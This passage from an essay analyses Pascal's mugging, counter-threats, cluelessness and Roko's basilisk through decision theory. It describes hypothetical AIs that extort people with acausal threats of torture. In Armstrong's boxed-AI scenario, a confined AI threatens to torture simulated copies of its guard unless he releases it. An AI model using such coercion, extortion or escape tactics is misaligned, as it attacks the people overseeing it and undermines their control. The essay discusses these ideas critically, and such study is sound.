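The mugger has actually spoken, unlike the imaginary benefactor who rewards refusal. The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* relies on this difference, and a reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that it might matter because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another reader agreed that the threat must provide some evidence but thought it might be too weak to matter much. "Nothing could possibly be that weak," Yudkowsky replied. In the worked example, a gap of about 0.1 per cent appears if a man with these powers is 1.001 times as likely to make his threat when he means it as when he means the opposite.

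Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's demand is evidence against his claim to have superpowers. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the effect of the demand depends on how much more or less likely a being with superpowers is to make it than an ordinary person. A being who could hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to demand ten livres. If such a being is a hundred times less likely than an ordinary swindler to ask for Pascal's wallet, and the chance that the mugger had superpowers was one in 100 million before he asked, it falls to about one in ten billion afterwards.

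This is a convincing reason to disbelieve the mugger, but it gives less support to the claim that the threats cancel. Cancellation depends on p minus q, and both are probabilities of outcomes that require someone to have the powers. If the mugger's begging makes it a hundred times less likely that he can kill anyone, it lowers the chance that he will kill those who refuse and the chance that he will kill those who pay by about the same factor, so the ratio between them barely changes. Evidence about which of the two he would do could change the ratio, and his threat to kill those who refuse is evidence of that kind.

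Hiller and Hasan could answer that unseen beings in the alley have not discredited themselves by begging, so the chance that one of them would reward Pascal for refusing has not fallen. This is true, but an unseen being could just as easily reward him for paying. If those two possibilities cancel out, they do not offset the mugger's own words.

A better rejoinder, from one reader of *Pascal's Mugging*, looks at a liar's incentives. If the stranger really has powers from outside the Matrix, he isn't an ordinary person, and facts about how often people keep their word may not apply to him. If he doesn't, he has already told an outrageous lie for profit and deserves no trust. The second case is overwhelmingly more likely, but the gap depends only on the first, because a man without powers will kill nobody whether or not he gets his five dollars. Someone replied that such a being's words and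 deeds would still be positively correlated, though more weakly than a human's.

Another reader pointed out that a being with real powers might exaggerate how many people it could kill and ask for six dollars, or ten. Paying would still be the way to avoid the harm, because the lie would be about the size of the threat. For the counter-threat to be true, the being has to want people to do the wrong thing. It could be testing humanity, for example, and planning to destroy everyone if its victim gives in to an absurd demand. A being that simply wants five dollars has an ordinary motive for punishing refusal and no obvious one for punishing payment, whereas a tester has a motive for punishing payment. Nobody knows how common testers would be among beings of this kind, so it is hard to say whether the mugger's threat is a reason to pay or to refuse. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence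 if the testers offset the sincere muggers to within 0.005 per cent.

Anyone who thinks the words of a threat are no evidence for it also has to allow for being wrong about that. The philosopher Derek Shiller made this point in a discussion of *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so someone's saying a thing is always some reason to believe it. Shiller argued that even if these philosophers are almost certainly mistaken, nobody should be completely sure that they are. Suppose a woman gives their view a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that if it is right, the threat is 10 per cent more probable than the counter-threat. The average gap between her two probabilities is then about 0.1 per cent, which is worth around 100 units in the example.

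Other replies concern the further harm that paying could do. A person who pays one mugger will soon meet others, and several of Yudkowsky's readers thought this was the real reason to refuse. In the example, a reputation as an easy target might lose the person 1,000 units, and then a gap of 0.1 per cent would no longer justify paying. The mugger can overcome any fixed loss by naming a larger number, but this is harder when the loss grows along with his claims. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that a habit of paying muggers would get in the way of responding to a genuine threat to 3^^^^3 people, if there ever were one. A participant in the EA Forum discussion argued similarly that if anyone can break the laws of physics and create unimaginable amounts of good, handing a wallet to a stranger is an unlikely way to make that happen, and the money might do more towards it elsewhere.

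This argument might well make refusal the better choice. It doesn't require the opposing threats to balance exactly, because its premise is that the vast stakes favour refusing. But that premise has to be defended case by case. The critic in the same discussion changed the story so that the money could buy only luxuries, and asked whether Pascal should pay then.

### The principle of indifference

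Defenders of cancellation have so far had no way to justify an exact tie, but the principle of indifference might give them one. It says that when the evidence favours none of several possibilities, a condition philosophers call evidential symmetry, a person should consider them equally likely. For example, someone who knows only that a coin is about to be tossed should give heads a probability of exactly 1/2, and choosing 0.4999 instead would be arbitrary. If a threat and its counter-threat are evidentially symmetrical, their probabilities p and q are exactly equal, however small they are and however little anybody knows about the threats.

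Many philosophers have rejected the principle because its answers depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of a book about which we know only that its cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of 1/2. If they are red, blue, green and so on through n colours, it gives red 1/n. Quantities that vary continuously cause the same trouble. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube's sides are shorter than half a metre. Such a cube has a volume of less than one eighth of a cubic metre, so spreading probability evenly over volumes gives a chance of 1/8.

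It is also easy to divide threats up in different ways. If there are two possibilities, a being who kills those who refuse and a being who kills those who pay, each gets half the probability. But a being might kill those who pay because it is testing them, because it despises weakness, or because it finds five dollars insulting. Counting each motive separately gives the original threat one quarter of the probability and the counter-threats three quarters. Listing several motives for punishing refusal instead could produce the opposite result. In either case, the gap between the two probabilities is thousands of times larger than the break-even figure.

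Greaves responds by restricting the principle. The examples show that it can't hold for every way of dividing the possibilities, but they don't show that it never holds. Medical researchers commonly start a statistical analysis with a "flat" prior that favours no result in advance, which is a form of indifference. A patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for accepting a doctor's interpretation of a test. Greaves admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction, but she thinks the principle clearly applies to two stories that are identical except that the actions are swapped.

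### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves defends the principle against a problem much broader than muggings. The philosopher James Lenman argued that people are clueless about the consequences of nearly everything they do, because most of those consequences lie in the distant, unforeseeable future. Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds and changes whom they run into. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, with different descendants, and over the centuries the effects far outweigh the good of helping one person cross a road.

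Greaves shows that these good and bad effects almost certainly won't cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. With a hundred times as many effects, the total will typically be ten times as far from zero.

Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story in which it does, there is a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which leaving her at the kerb produces the same dictator. A person should give both stories exactly the same probability, so together they contribute nothing to the difference in expected value. Only the foreseeable benefit of helping her remains. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it does not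 weaken the ordinary reasons for acting.

This is a good answer to the worry about typing QWERTYUIOP. The stories in which typing it kills people are otherwise the same as those in which typing it saves them, and no evidence favours either. Yudkowsky may be right that an AI using the Solomonoff prior would find a slight difference between them. But that difference would come from the choice of programming language, not from any feature of the world, so it is a doubtful reason to prefer one key to another and may be better evidence of a fault in the prior.

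Greaves describes complex cluelessness as having some reason to think that one action will have systematically better long-run effects, some reason to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets prevent children's deaths, which is the benefit that charity evaluators count. Saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, and the principle of indifference doesn't imply that a dispute has even odds just because it is inconclusive.

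A threat that somebody has actually made belongs in this second group. Its exact counterpart would differ in what the mugger said as well as in what he will do, and his words are part of the evidence. People tend to do what they say, which is a reason to believe him. There is no formula for weighing this against the reasons to doubt him, which are that the threat may be a test and that powerful beings have little need of five dollars.

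Greaves tentatively suggests that a person in this position may have a range of probabilities for each outcome, all allowed by her evidence, rather than a single one. The difference between p and q could then range from 0.1 per cent of p in the threat's favour to 0.1 per cent against it. In the worked example, paying would gain her 95 units at one end of the range and lose her 105 at the other. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal one permits any action unless some alternative is better across the whole range, so it would allow her to pay or to refuse. A stricter one forbids an action if some alternative is better anywhere in the range, so it would forbid both. Under the liberal rule, she can keep her money without claiming that the two threats exactly cancel, but the rule gives her no reason to refuse rather than pay.

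The boundary between simple and complex cluelessness is disputed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply to Greaves's paper in the same journal, *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even the old lady example can be made into a complex case, since helping her might encourage other people to be kind or might hold up an ambulance, and these effects are not counterparts of each other.

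Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on this difficulty. A mugger persuades a modern descendant of Pascal that a pint of beer has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion future lives, which makes it worth ten lives on average. He then warns Pascal that every other choice is a mugging too. For example, one of two grocery shops is near an embassy, and if Pascal drives there he might crash into an envoy who is about to conclude a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can tell a similar story about the other shop, so the risks will balance out. The shop near the embassy is a soothing light blue, while the other is a fierce orange. His custom might help the blue shop stay open until a future leader shops there, goes home calm and avoids a rash decision.

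The mugger rejects Pascal's conclusion. He says that people can tell a story about each shop, but the two stories needn't be equally plausible, and the smallest difference is enough to settle the choice. Given the rule that Pascal follows, the mugger is right. In the true counterpart of the first story, the envoy drives past the orange shop, and the embassy's location is evidence that this is less likely. Hiller and Hasan do not accept that expected utility requires people to live as Balfour's mugger describes, because they believe that at least some of these risks have symmetrical partners. They agree that their solution works only for those risks.

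### The reversal test

*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, a post by a forum user called Sanjay, proposes a simpler check, the Reversal/Inconsistency Test. If an argument seems to support an action, and an equally valid argument seems to support something inconsistent with that action, Sanjay treats the case as a Pascal's mugging and ignores it. The original mugger's argument fails the test because an unseen "anti-mugger" might reward Pascal for refusing. Sanjay also invents goblins who will subject everyone to ages of foul smells unless his readers give him 90 per cent of their income. He asks whether there is any reason to think that these donations would make the goblins less likely to appear rather than more.

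The test gives the right answer for goblins and is quick to apply, but having an argument on each side is little evidence of how probable each side is. A critic in the comments considered an ordinary robber with a gun. One could construct an argument that the robber plans to shoot only people who hand over their wallets, but given what everyone knows about robbers, it is still safer to hand over the wallet. A defender of the test replied that the opposite outcome isn't comparably plausible in this case, so the robber's threat passes the test. That is a fair reply, but it requires comparing the probabilities before applying the test, and comparing them was the original problem.

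Another of Sanjay's examples goes wrong in a different way. A prophet called Cassie, whose hundred detailed predictions have all come true, announces that her country will probably explode. It can be saved only if everyone stamps the correct foot at the same moment. Stamping the wrong foot will destroy it at once, and she hasn't said which foot is correct. A politician campaigns for everyone to stamp the left. Sanjay says that this proposal fails the test, since stamping the left foot is as likely to bring doom as to prevent it. But as a commenter noticed, doing nothing is also dangerous. If the country has an 80 per cent chance of exploding anyway, stamping either foot raises its chance of survival from 20 to 50 per cent. The reasons for choosing one foot over the other cancel out, but the reason for stamping remains. Sanjay does allow for the most sensible course, going back to ask Cassie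 about the other foot.

Sanjay also applied the test to AI safety as he thought some people saw it. He assumed for the sake of argument that human-level AI had one chance in a trillion of arriving within 200 years. If it came before researchers had learned to make AI pursue the goals people intend, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving, and extinction would mean the loss of 10^20 lives. The expected loss would then be at least 50 million lives. Sanjay asked whether research done so early would help, since it might speed up the development of dangerous systems or set the field in a bad direction. He concluded that the case fails on these assumptions, and stressed that the problem was that nobody could usefully act on it, however likely it was.

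The commenter who had brought up the robber replied that people who work towards something are generally more likely to bring it closer than to push it away. With Sanjay's figures, the difference could be tiny, since research that reduced the danger by a net one ten-millionth would still save five lives on average. His list of ways in which research might backfire gives reasons to be unsure whether it does more good or more harm, as Greaves's arguments about population do for bed nets, but it doesn't show that the good and bad effects are equal.

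Shiller objected that the anti-mugger would have to be almost exactly as probable as the mugger. Sanjay replied that he was inventing the anti-mugger and could make the payoff for refusing as large as he liked. If the anti-mugger is a thousand times less probable, he can offer a million times as much. Shiller answered that this proves too much, because the same reasoning would mean that no ordinary good deed was ever worth doing. Someone deciding whether to give to an animal charity could imagine a demon who will torture everyone on Earth forever if they donate, and could always make the torture bad enough to outweigh the demon's improbability. The problem goes away because this demon has an exact counterpart, who will inflict the same torture if they don't donate. No evidence favors either demon, so the two cancel, and the decision depends on the benefit to the animals. Symmetry doesn't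 support Sanjay's larger payoff in this way, because the mugger's actual offer is a different size and an actual person is making it.

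## Do counter-threats defeat Roko's basilisk and similar AI threats?

The mugger's words made his threat slightly more likely than its opposite. Roko's basilisk has no such support, because the AI it describes doesn't exist and has never threatened anyone. A counter-threat therefore has a better chance of cancelling the basilisk. But Roko also suggested a motive for the AI, and a motive, like testimony, can make a threat more likely than its opposite.

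### Roko's argument

In July 2010 Roko was writing about a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Such an AI could do so much good that it would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. He called this "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He thought the AI would single out people who had considered his argument, since they were best placed to predict what it would do. The argument is called a basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with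 a glance, because considering it would put people at risk.

According to LessWrong's account of the episode, Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, not that anyone should give in to its threat. In most later versions, the AI is no longer benevolent. Its goal is simply to have been built, and it punishes everyone who knew it was possible and did not help. These versions avoid one of Yudkowsky's objections, that an AI faithful to human values would not torture people.

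Yudkowsky responded by calling Roko an idiot, deleting the post and banning the subject from the site for several years. Roko had mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's research institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to prevent more of them. He also wrote that such AIs could have a motive to carry out their threats only if people thought about them in enough detail. Outsiders took this to mean that LessWrong's users believed the argument, though most users who commented had rejected it.

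In 2014 Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right. He had been shocked that Roko, who believed the idea would get people tortured, had promptly published it. He deleted the post because some unknown variant might work and readers had nothing to gain from seeing it, but the ban made the idea famous.

The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), examines how Roko's basilisk draws on older religious arguments. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon reports that a new user worried about the basilisk arrives about once a month. In his experience, further explanation rarely satisfies these users, and he suggests exercise, sleep, talking to a friend and, if the worry persists, seeing a therapist.

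### Counter-basilisks

The counter-threat objection is easy to apply here because anyone can imagine another AI. The table shows how several possible AIs might treat a person who helps build the basilisk and a person who does nothing.

| Possible AI | Person who helps the basilisk | Person who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The basilisk | Spared | Punished |
| A rival that also wants to exist | Punished for helping a competitor | Punished, perhaps less |
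| An opponent of extortion | Punished for giving in | Spared or rewarded |
| An AI that only rewards its own helpers | Nothing | Nothing |
| An AI with no interest in the past | Nothing | Nothing |

As with the mugger, helping is the better choice only if (p − q)V > c, where p and q are now the probabilities of being punished for refusing and for helping. The cost, c, is much higher than five dollars, since helping Roko's AI means giving up all of one's spare income, but eternal torture would outweigh that too.

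Of the AIs in the table, only the opponent of extortion is a true mirror image of the basilisk. An AI that only offers rewards doesn't threaten people who help the basilisk, but it gives them a better use for their money. One LessWrong user imagined a bidding war between such AIs. If the basilisk punishes people who don't help, a competitor could add a reward for those who do. Another could offer the same terms for a single cent, and a third could drop the punishment. The user argued that sensible people would support the most generous AI, so the basilisk would lose. Someone replied that an AI could promise anything, because its helpers would have no way to hold it to the promise. That objection is fair, but it also weakens the basilisk's threat, because its helpers can only guess that it would spare them.

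### Are some goals likelier than their mirror images?

In January 2026 a worried LessWrong user asked whether there was any stronger reason to dismiss such threats than the usual reasons for not paying a mugger. Several people answered with counter-basilisks. The questioner did not accept that the probabilities cancelled, and later defended this objection in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a post that other users voted down.

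The best argument on the questioner's side is that wanting to have been built is a very common goal among possible AIs, while the opposite goal is rare. An AI that wants to make paperclips will make more of them if it exists, and the same is true of an AI with almost any other aim. A god who rewards belief can be turned into a god who punishes it by changing a word, but reversing the basilisk requires an AI that resents its own existence or has some special reason to punish the people who helped it.

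The questioner also argued that the basilisk is far less remote than the mugger's magic, because it would arise on our own planet, perhaps within a few decades, and partly because of human actions. It is also the most widely discussed version of the idea, so a future AI might expect more people to respond to it than to an obscure alternative.

The most effective reply came from a user called interstice, who suggested that there could be two AIs that each want to exist and hate the other. The second could torture anyone who helped the first, and would have the same ordinary motive as the basilisk, so the reply doesn't require an AI that regrets being built. Making one AI more likely generally makes its competitors less likely, and nobody knows which will win.

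However, threats from rival AIs don't automatically cancel out. Suppose five possible AIs are equally likely to be built, and each would inflict 100 units of harm on anyone who did nothing for it. A bystander is at risk from all five, but someone who helps one of them is at risk from only four. Helping therefore looks better, just as betting on some god looked better than betting on none in the "ecumenical" reply to the many-gods objection. But each AI might punish people who helped a competitor more harshly than bystanders, since they did more to hinder it. If the harsher penalty is 125 units, the two choices are equally bad, because 4 × 125 = 5 × 100. If it is higher, doing nothing is safer.

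Nobody knows whether the penalty would be 110 or 150. The questioner thought the various AIs might avoid this competition by agreeing to punish everyone who helped none of them. Interstice doubted that AIs with unrelated goals would naturally ally, and suggested that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group. If attempts to give AI human values partly succeed, many of the resulting AIs will resemble one another, while the failures could have all sorts of aims.

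They also disagreed about how much anyone can know about such minds. The questioner compared the problem to playing against a chess program, whose moves a person can't predict, though they can predict that it will usually value a queen more than a pawn. Interstice answered that people understand chess well and have watched countless games, but have no comparable theory of how superintelligent AIs would bargain. The analogy supports the claim that an AI would want to exist, but gives much less support to the crucial claim that it would torture people over past events.

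The questioner thought obeying the basilisk would almost certainly change the probability of something terrible by more than one in 1,000. Another participant guessed one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. He pointed out that the AI would have to be able to reconstruct him from records, find it worth the trouble, care about what he in particular had done, and meet no resistance from other AIs with better uses for the resources. These are good reasons to lower p, but most of them lower q too, since a counter-basilisk would also have to reconstruct its victims.

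So the motive breaks the exact symmetry that cancellation requires. This doesn't mean anyone should help, because the rivals and the opponents of extortion have motives too, and nobody can confidently weigh all these motives against one another. This is a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Someone relying only on the counter-threat objection would have no clear guidance.

### What an acausal threat requires

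The reply from decision theory avoids this comparison and focuses on why the AI would carry out the punishment at all. The basilisk can't send a message as an ordinary blackmailer does, because it doesn't exist until after its victims have made their choices. It is supposed to work as an acausal threat, in which the victim predicts what the threatener would do and gives in because of that prediction.

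The idea comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. LessWrong gives an example with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| Defect | $15 | $1 |

Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, a player considers only what her choice would cause. Defecting pays five dollars more if the other player cooperates and one dollar more if the other player defects, so both players defect and get a dollar each. But if a player faces an exact copy of herself, both will make the same choice. They will get either ten dollars each or one dollar each, so cooperating seems better. Yudkowsky designed his timeless decision theory to reach this answer. A player who follows it takes into account that the same reasoning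 produces both choices, even though neither choice causes the other.

Roko applied this to players who live at different times. In LessWrong's version, Alice lives first and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob can't yet do anything to her.

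This works only if two conditions hold:

- Each side can predict the other. Alice must know what Bob will really do, and Bob must be able to work out how Alice chooses.
- Each side's conduct depends on the other's. Bob punishes Alice only if she refuses, and Alice pays only because he really would punish her.

If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or not, and hurting her can't change that and would only use up resources. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

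He didn't think it was enough. Anyone who accepts that two copies of an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma already accepts that a choice can matter for reasons other than its effects. An AI that accepted this might carry out a punishment because being the kind of AI that punishes had led people to help it.

In the January 2026 discussion, a LessWrong user called tailcalled argued that a powerful AI probably wouldn't reason like this unless someone built it to. An AI that starts out with causal decision theory has a reason to reprogram itself to keep its promises and threats, because other agents will then take them seriously. But it cares only about future effects, so it would apply the new rule to future bargains and ignore people who made their choices before the change. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that an AI might also care about how many possible worlds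 it exists in, and might choose its policy with all of them in mind. That is possible, but it assumes an AI that already departs from causal decision theory.

### Why the AI would rather bluff

Even an AI that accepts acausal reasoning needs something to gain from punishing people. Let G be the value to the AI of a person's help, and K the cost of punishing that person for refusing. Let a be the probability that she helps if the AI really would punish her, and b the probability that she helps if it wouldn't. A policy of punishing refusers is worth having only if

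(a − b)G > (1 − a)K.

The left side is what the AI gains from the extra help, and the right side is the resources it expects to use on punishment. The gain depends on the difference between a and b. If a frightened person would help whether or not the threat was real, a and b are equal and the left side is zero. The AI does best if people believe in the punishment and it never has to carry it out.

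Yudkowsky's main argument in 2014 was that people can't tell these two cases apart. To make a higher than b, a person would have to know the AI's mind well enough to distinguish a real threat from a bluff. He wrote that there was "literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge" to be blackmailed in this way, even on purpose. Raemon adds that vaguely imagining a future AI doesn't count as predicting it, and that predicting it properly might take a brain the size of a planet. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* applies the same condition to friendly bargains, which work only if both sides are intelligent enough to predict each other.

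One objection is that the required difference could be tiny. Control of a whole galaxy might be at stake for the AI, while a simulated punishment might use almost none of its resources. If G is a million times K, a difference of about one in a million between a and b is enough. A commenter on Raemon's post asked why an AI would not punish people if doing so made their cooperation even slightly more likely. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI could use even fewer resources by punishing people in only a small, random selection of possible worlds.

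But torturing humans may set an AI back more than it seems, because other powerful AIs might object. The same post considers an AI that expects to lose one millionth of its resources to a rival that dislikes the torture of humans. To be worthwhile, the torture policy would have to improve the AI's prospects by at least that much. The philosopher and AI researcher Andrew Critch expects distant superintelligences to deal with each other through widely shared norms, which Raemon presents as more reassuring than the picture of a lone blackmailer. The worried user replied that such norms might protect only the superintelligences, just as people exclude animals from their bargains with each other.

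A second objection is that a person needs to understand only the short argument for punishing her, because if the AI accepts that argument, nothing else about its mind matters. But whether the AI accepts the argument depends on the rest of its mind. An AI could work through the same reasoning, recognise that people would find it persuasive, and then decide not to spend resources on punishment. Someone in the present can't distinguish this AI from one that would carry out the threat.

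It is hard to be sure that a − b is exactly zero for everyone who will ever think about the problem. A reply that depends only on human ignorance therefore leaves a little doubt, which a policy of refusal is meant to remove.

### Refusal as a policy

Suppose a woman resolves never to let such a threat affect what she does. Then a equals b whatever she knows about the AI, so the left side of the formula is zero however large G is, and punishing her is a waste. She can still work on AI, as long as the threat doesn't change her decision.

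The policy of refusal doesn't need the probabilities to cancel. Suppose the basilisk is certain to be built and has no rivals, and that no AI would ever punish people for helping. Then q is zero and the counter-threat objection fails. Refusal still works, because it removes the AI's reason to punish and so lowers p, which the counter-threat objection treats as fixed.

Yudkowsky had already proposed this in his 2010 comment, where he recommended accepting mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignoring all attempts at acausal blackmail. A trader offers something in return, whereas a blackmailer spends resources on something he would otherwise have no reason to do. LessWrong links the advice to updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best act in each situation. Giving in may be the best act once a blackmailer has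 made a threat, but someone who is known to give in will receive more threats.

Yudkowsky has suggested a subtler policy for demands that are merely greedy. For example, two people must divide ten dollars, and both get nothing if they can't agree. One demands six dollars, but the other thinks five would be fair. The second person can accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, and would have expected more by asking for a fair share.

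One objection to relying on refusal is that the AI might commit first to punishing refusers, even if nobody ever gives in. But it would bear all the losses from such a commitment, and would have a reason to make one only if it expected people to respond. Another objection is that, according to LessWrong, no one has yet proved that an ideal decision theory would be immune to blackmail, or worked out exactly what a world free of blackmail would look like.

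Someone who has already been worrying may also fear that it is too late to adopt the policy, a concern raised in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. But the formula includes only the probabilities that the person will help, and fear by itself doesn't change them. A frightened person who refuses has given the AI nothing, and punishing her would be as pointless as punishing someone who had never heard the argument.

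A more serious problem is that other people might give in. If some would, the AI might gain by threatening everyone, especially if it can't tell who would respond. One person's refusal weakens that incentive only slightly, and giving in would strengthen it.

### Harms that refusal does not prevent

Refusing to bargain works only against an agent that punishes people to influence them. An AI might instead torment people because it enjoys doing so, or because its designers told it to. One participant in the January 2026 discussion imagined an AI that tortures everyone but may spare a few people who helped create it, because it likes them. Refusing to bargain would not protect anyone from this AI, since it isn't offering a deal.

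In that case a person has to go back to comparing probabilities: how likely such an AI is to exist, and whether having helped would make it kinder or crueller to her. The participant doubted that anyone could know why it would like some people more than others. A cruel AI with no need to reward its helpers has little reason to treat them well, so p may be barely larger than q, but this doesn't follow from the policy of refusal.

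An AI that would harm everyone equally is a different matter. Helping it would bring no protection, so its cruelty gives nobody a reason to help. (Whether people should try to prevent an AI from killing everyone is a separate question, and one that doesn't depend on any threat.)

People could also build a punishing AI out of fear. Each might worry that the others would succeed and that the AI would then punish everyone who hadn't contributed. This requires nothing acausal, since the builders would program the punishment themselves. A participant in the discussion observed that the fear makes sense only if people have somehow settled on this particular sort of AI. If they can coordinate well enough to do that, they ought to be able to agree on something less horrible.

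The argument from human ignorance may also not apply to advanced AIs. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that these threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once advanced AIs existed. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's reasoning as closely as Alice needed to inspect Bob's. They could then no longer rely on being unable to tell a real threat from a bluff, so they would need a sound policy of refusal.

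### Threats of simulation

In *The AI in a box boxes you*, Stuart Armstrong described a threat that doesn't depend on influencing the past. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* dates the story to 2 February 2010, five months before Roko's post. An AI confined to a computer tells its guard that if he doesn't release it, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand years. The copies will relive his last five minutes exactly, and the torture will begin only if they also refuse to let the AI out. The AI asks how sure he is that he is outside the box.

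If there are a million copies of the person deciding whether to release the AI, and he can't tell whether he is one of them, the chance that he is the original is about one in a million. The counter-threat objection is weak here because the AI exists, has made its threat and has an obvious motive, so the probability of torture may be substantial. He has good reason to fear what the AI would do once free, since it has just shown that it is willing to torture millions of people. But that fear rests on evidence about the AI's character rather than on an imagined counter-threat.

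A policy of refusal does better. The copies think exactly as the guard does, so if he never gives in to such threats, they will all refuse too. The AI then gains nothing by creating them, and if it can predict him, it has no reason to do so. It may still make the threat, because that takes little effort.

However, the AI might have to run a copy of the guard to find out what he would do. That copy would hear the threat and refuse, and torturing it afterwards would achieve nothing with this guard. If other guards were watching, the AI might torture the copy anyway to show them that it carries out its threats. Unlike the basilisk's punishment, this one could influence people who had not yet chosen. Refusing is therefore a much safer policy if all the guards share it, and safer still if they can switch the machine off.

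The LessWrong post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* tries to remove blackmail from the problem. It asks readers to consider whether they should do all they can to create an observer who is asking the same question and who will suffer a horrible fate if the answer is no. Anyone who answers no might be such an observer, created by someone who answered yes.

The post compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the world is what it seems, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever asks the question. Under the second, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers, nearly all of whom are asking it. A given observer is therefore about 10,000 times more likely to be asking the question under the second hypothesis. The post argues that this gives anyone asking it very clear evidence of being in a simulation.

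But that factor has to be multiplied by the second hypothesis's initial odds. If those were one in a trillion, they are now one in 100 million. The post's writer later doubted even this increase, because both hypotheses include exactly one observer who is *me*, and it isn't clear that adding more observers makes my experience any likelier.

The counter-threat objection is also stronger here than it was against Armstrong's AI. One can imagine a universe filled with observers who are asking the same question and will suffer if they answer yes. Asking the question is just as likely in that universe, so the factor of 10,000 applies to both hypotheses and doesn't favor either one. The simulators in the second universe might also have a motive, which is to deter people from creating victims. Which hypothesis is more likely still depends on their starting probabilities, which nobody knows.

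Refusal helps against some of these simulators, the ones who created victims because they themselves answered yes. If everyone who reasons the same way answers no, none of them will create any. Refusal can't stop simulators who think differently or who enjoy cruelty. One commenter on the post pointed out that anyone who took the argument seriously would fear simulators of his own and be busy trying to please them. He might even punish people for fear of being punished if he didn't, in a chain that could continue until the end of the universe.

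Another commenter proposed making a counter-threat real, using an idea he credited to Rolf Nelson. People could commit to creating thousands of AIs in simulated worlds and punishing any that tortured simulated beings. An AI that couldn't tell whether its own world was real would then have a reason to behave well. People can make this threat more probable by preparing to carry it out, which gives it an advantage over an imagined counter-basilisk. The post's writer thought it might work as a deterrent but disliked the idea of creating intelligent beings in order to punish them for doing the wrong thing.

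## What happens when the list of hypothetical threats is infinite?

The decisions so far have involved only a few competing threats, but anyone can keep inventing more, and the Solomonoff prior assigns every computable one a nonzero probability. Martin expected an endless supply of rival gods to cancel out in the long run. Whether infinitely many threats of finite harm cancel out depends on how fast their expected harms shrink, and sometimes on the order in which they are added.

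### Sums that never end

Each threat adds one term to the sum, equal to its probability multiplied by the harm. The term is positive if the threat is a reason to comply and negative if it is a reason to refuse. To add up an endless list, mathematicians look at the running totals. The running totals of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which approach 1, so the sum converges and its total is 1.

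An infinite list of threats causes no trouble if the expected harms shrink fast enough. Suppose the threats have expected harms of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each has a counter-threat of equal size and opposite sign. The threats add up to 1 and the counter-threats to −1, so they cancel. The order in which they are added makes no difference because the sum is absolutely convergent, meaning that it would still be finite if every minus sign became a plus.

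Other sums diverge. The best-known example in decision theory is the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The prize is 2 dollars if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. The nth outcome has a probability of 1/2^n and pays 2^n dollars, so each outcome adds one dollar to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... grows without limit. A player who cared only about expected value would pay any price for a ticket, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that few people would pay more than 20 dollars.

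In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows only with the logarithm of money. Someone with no other money would then value a ticket the same as a sure 4 dollars. But if the nth prize is e^(2^n) dollars, its logarithm is 2^n, and the expected utility is infinite again.

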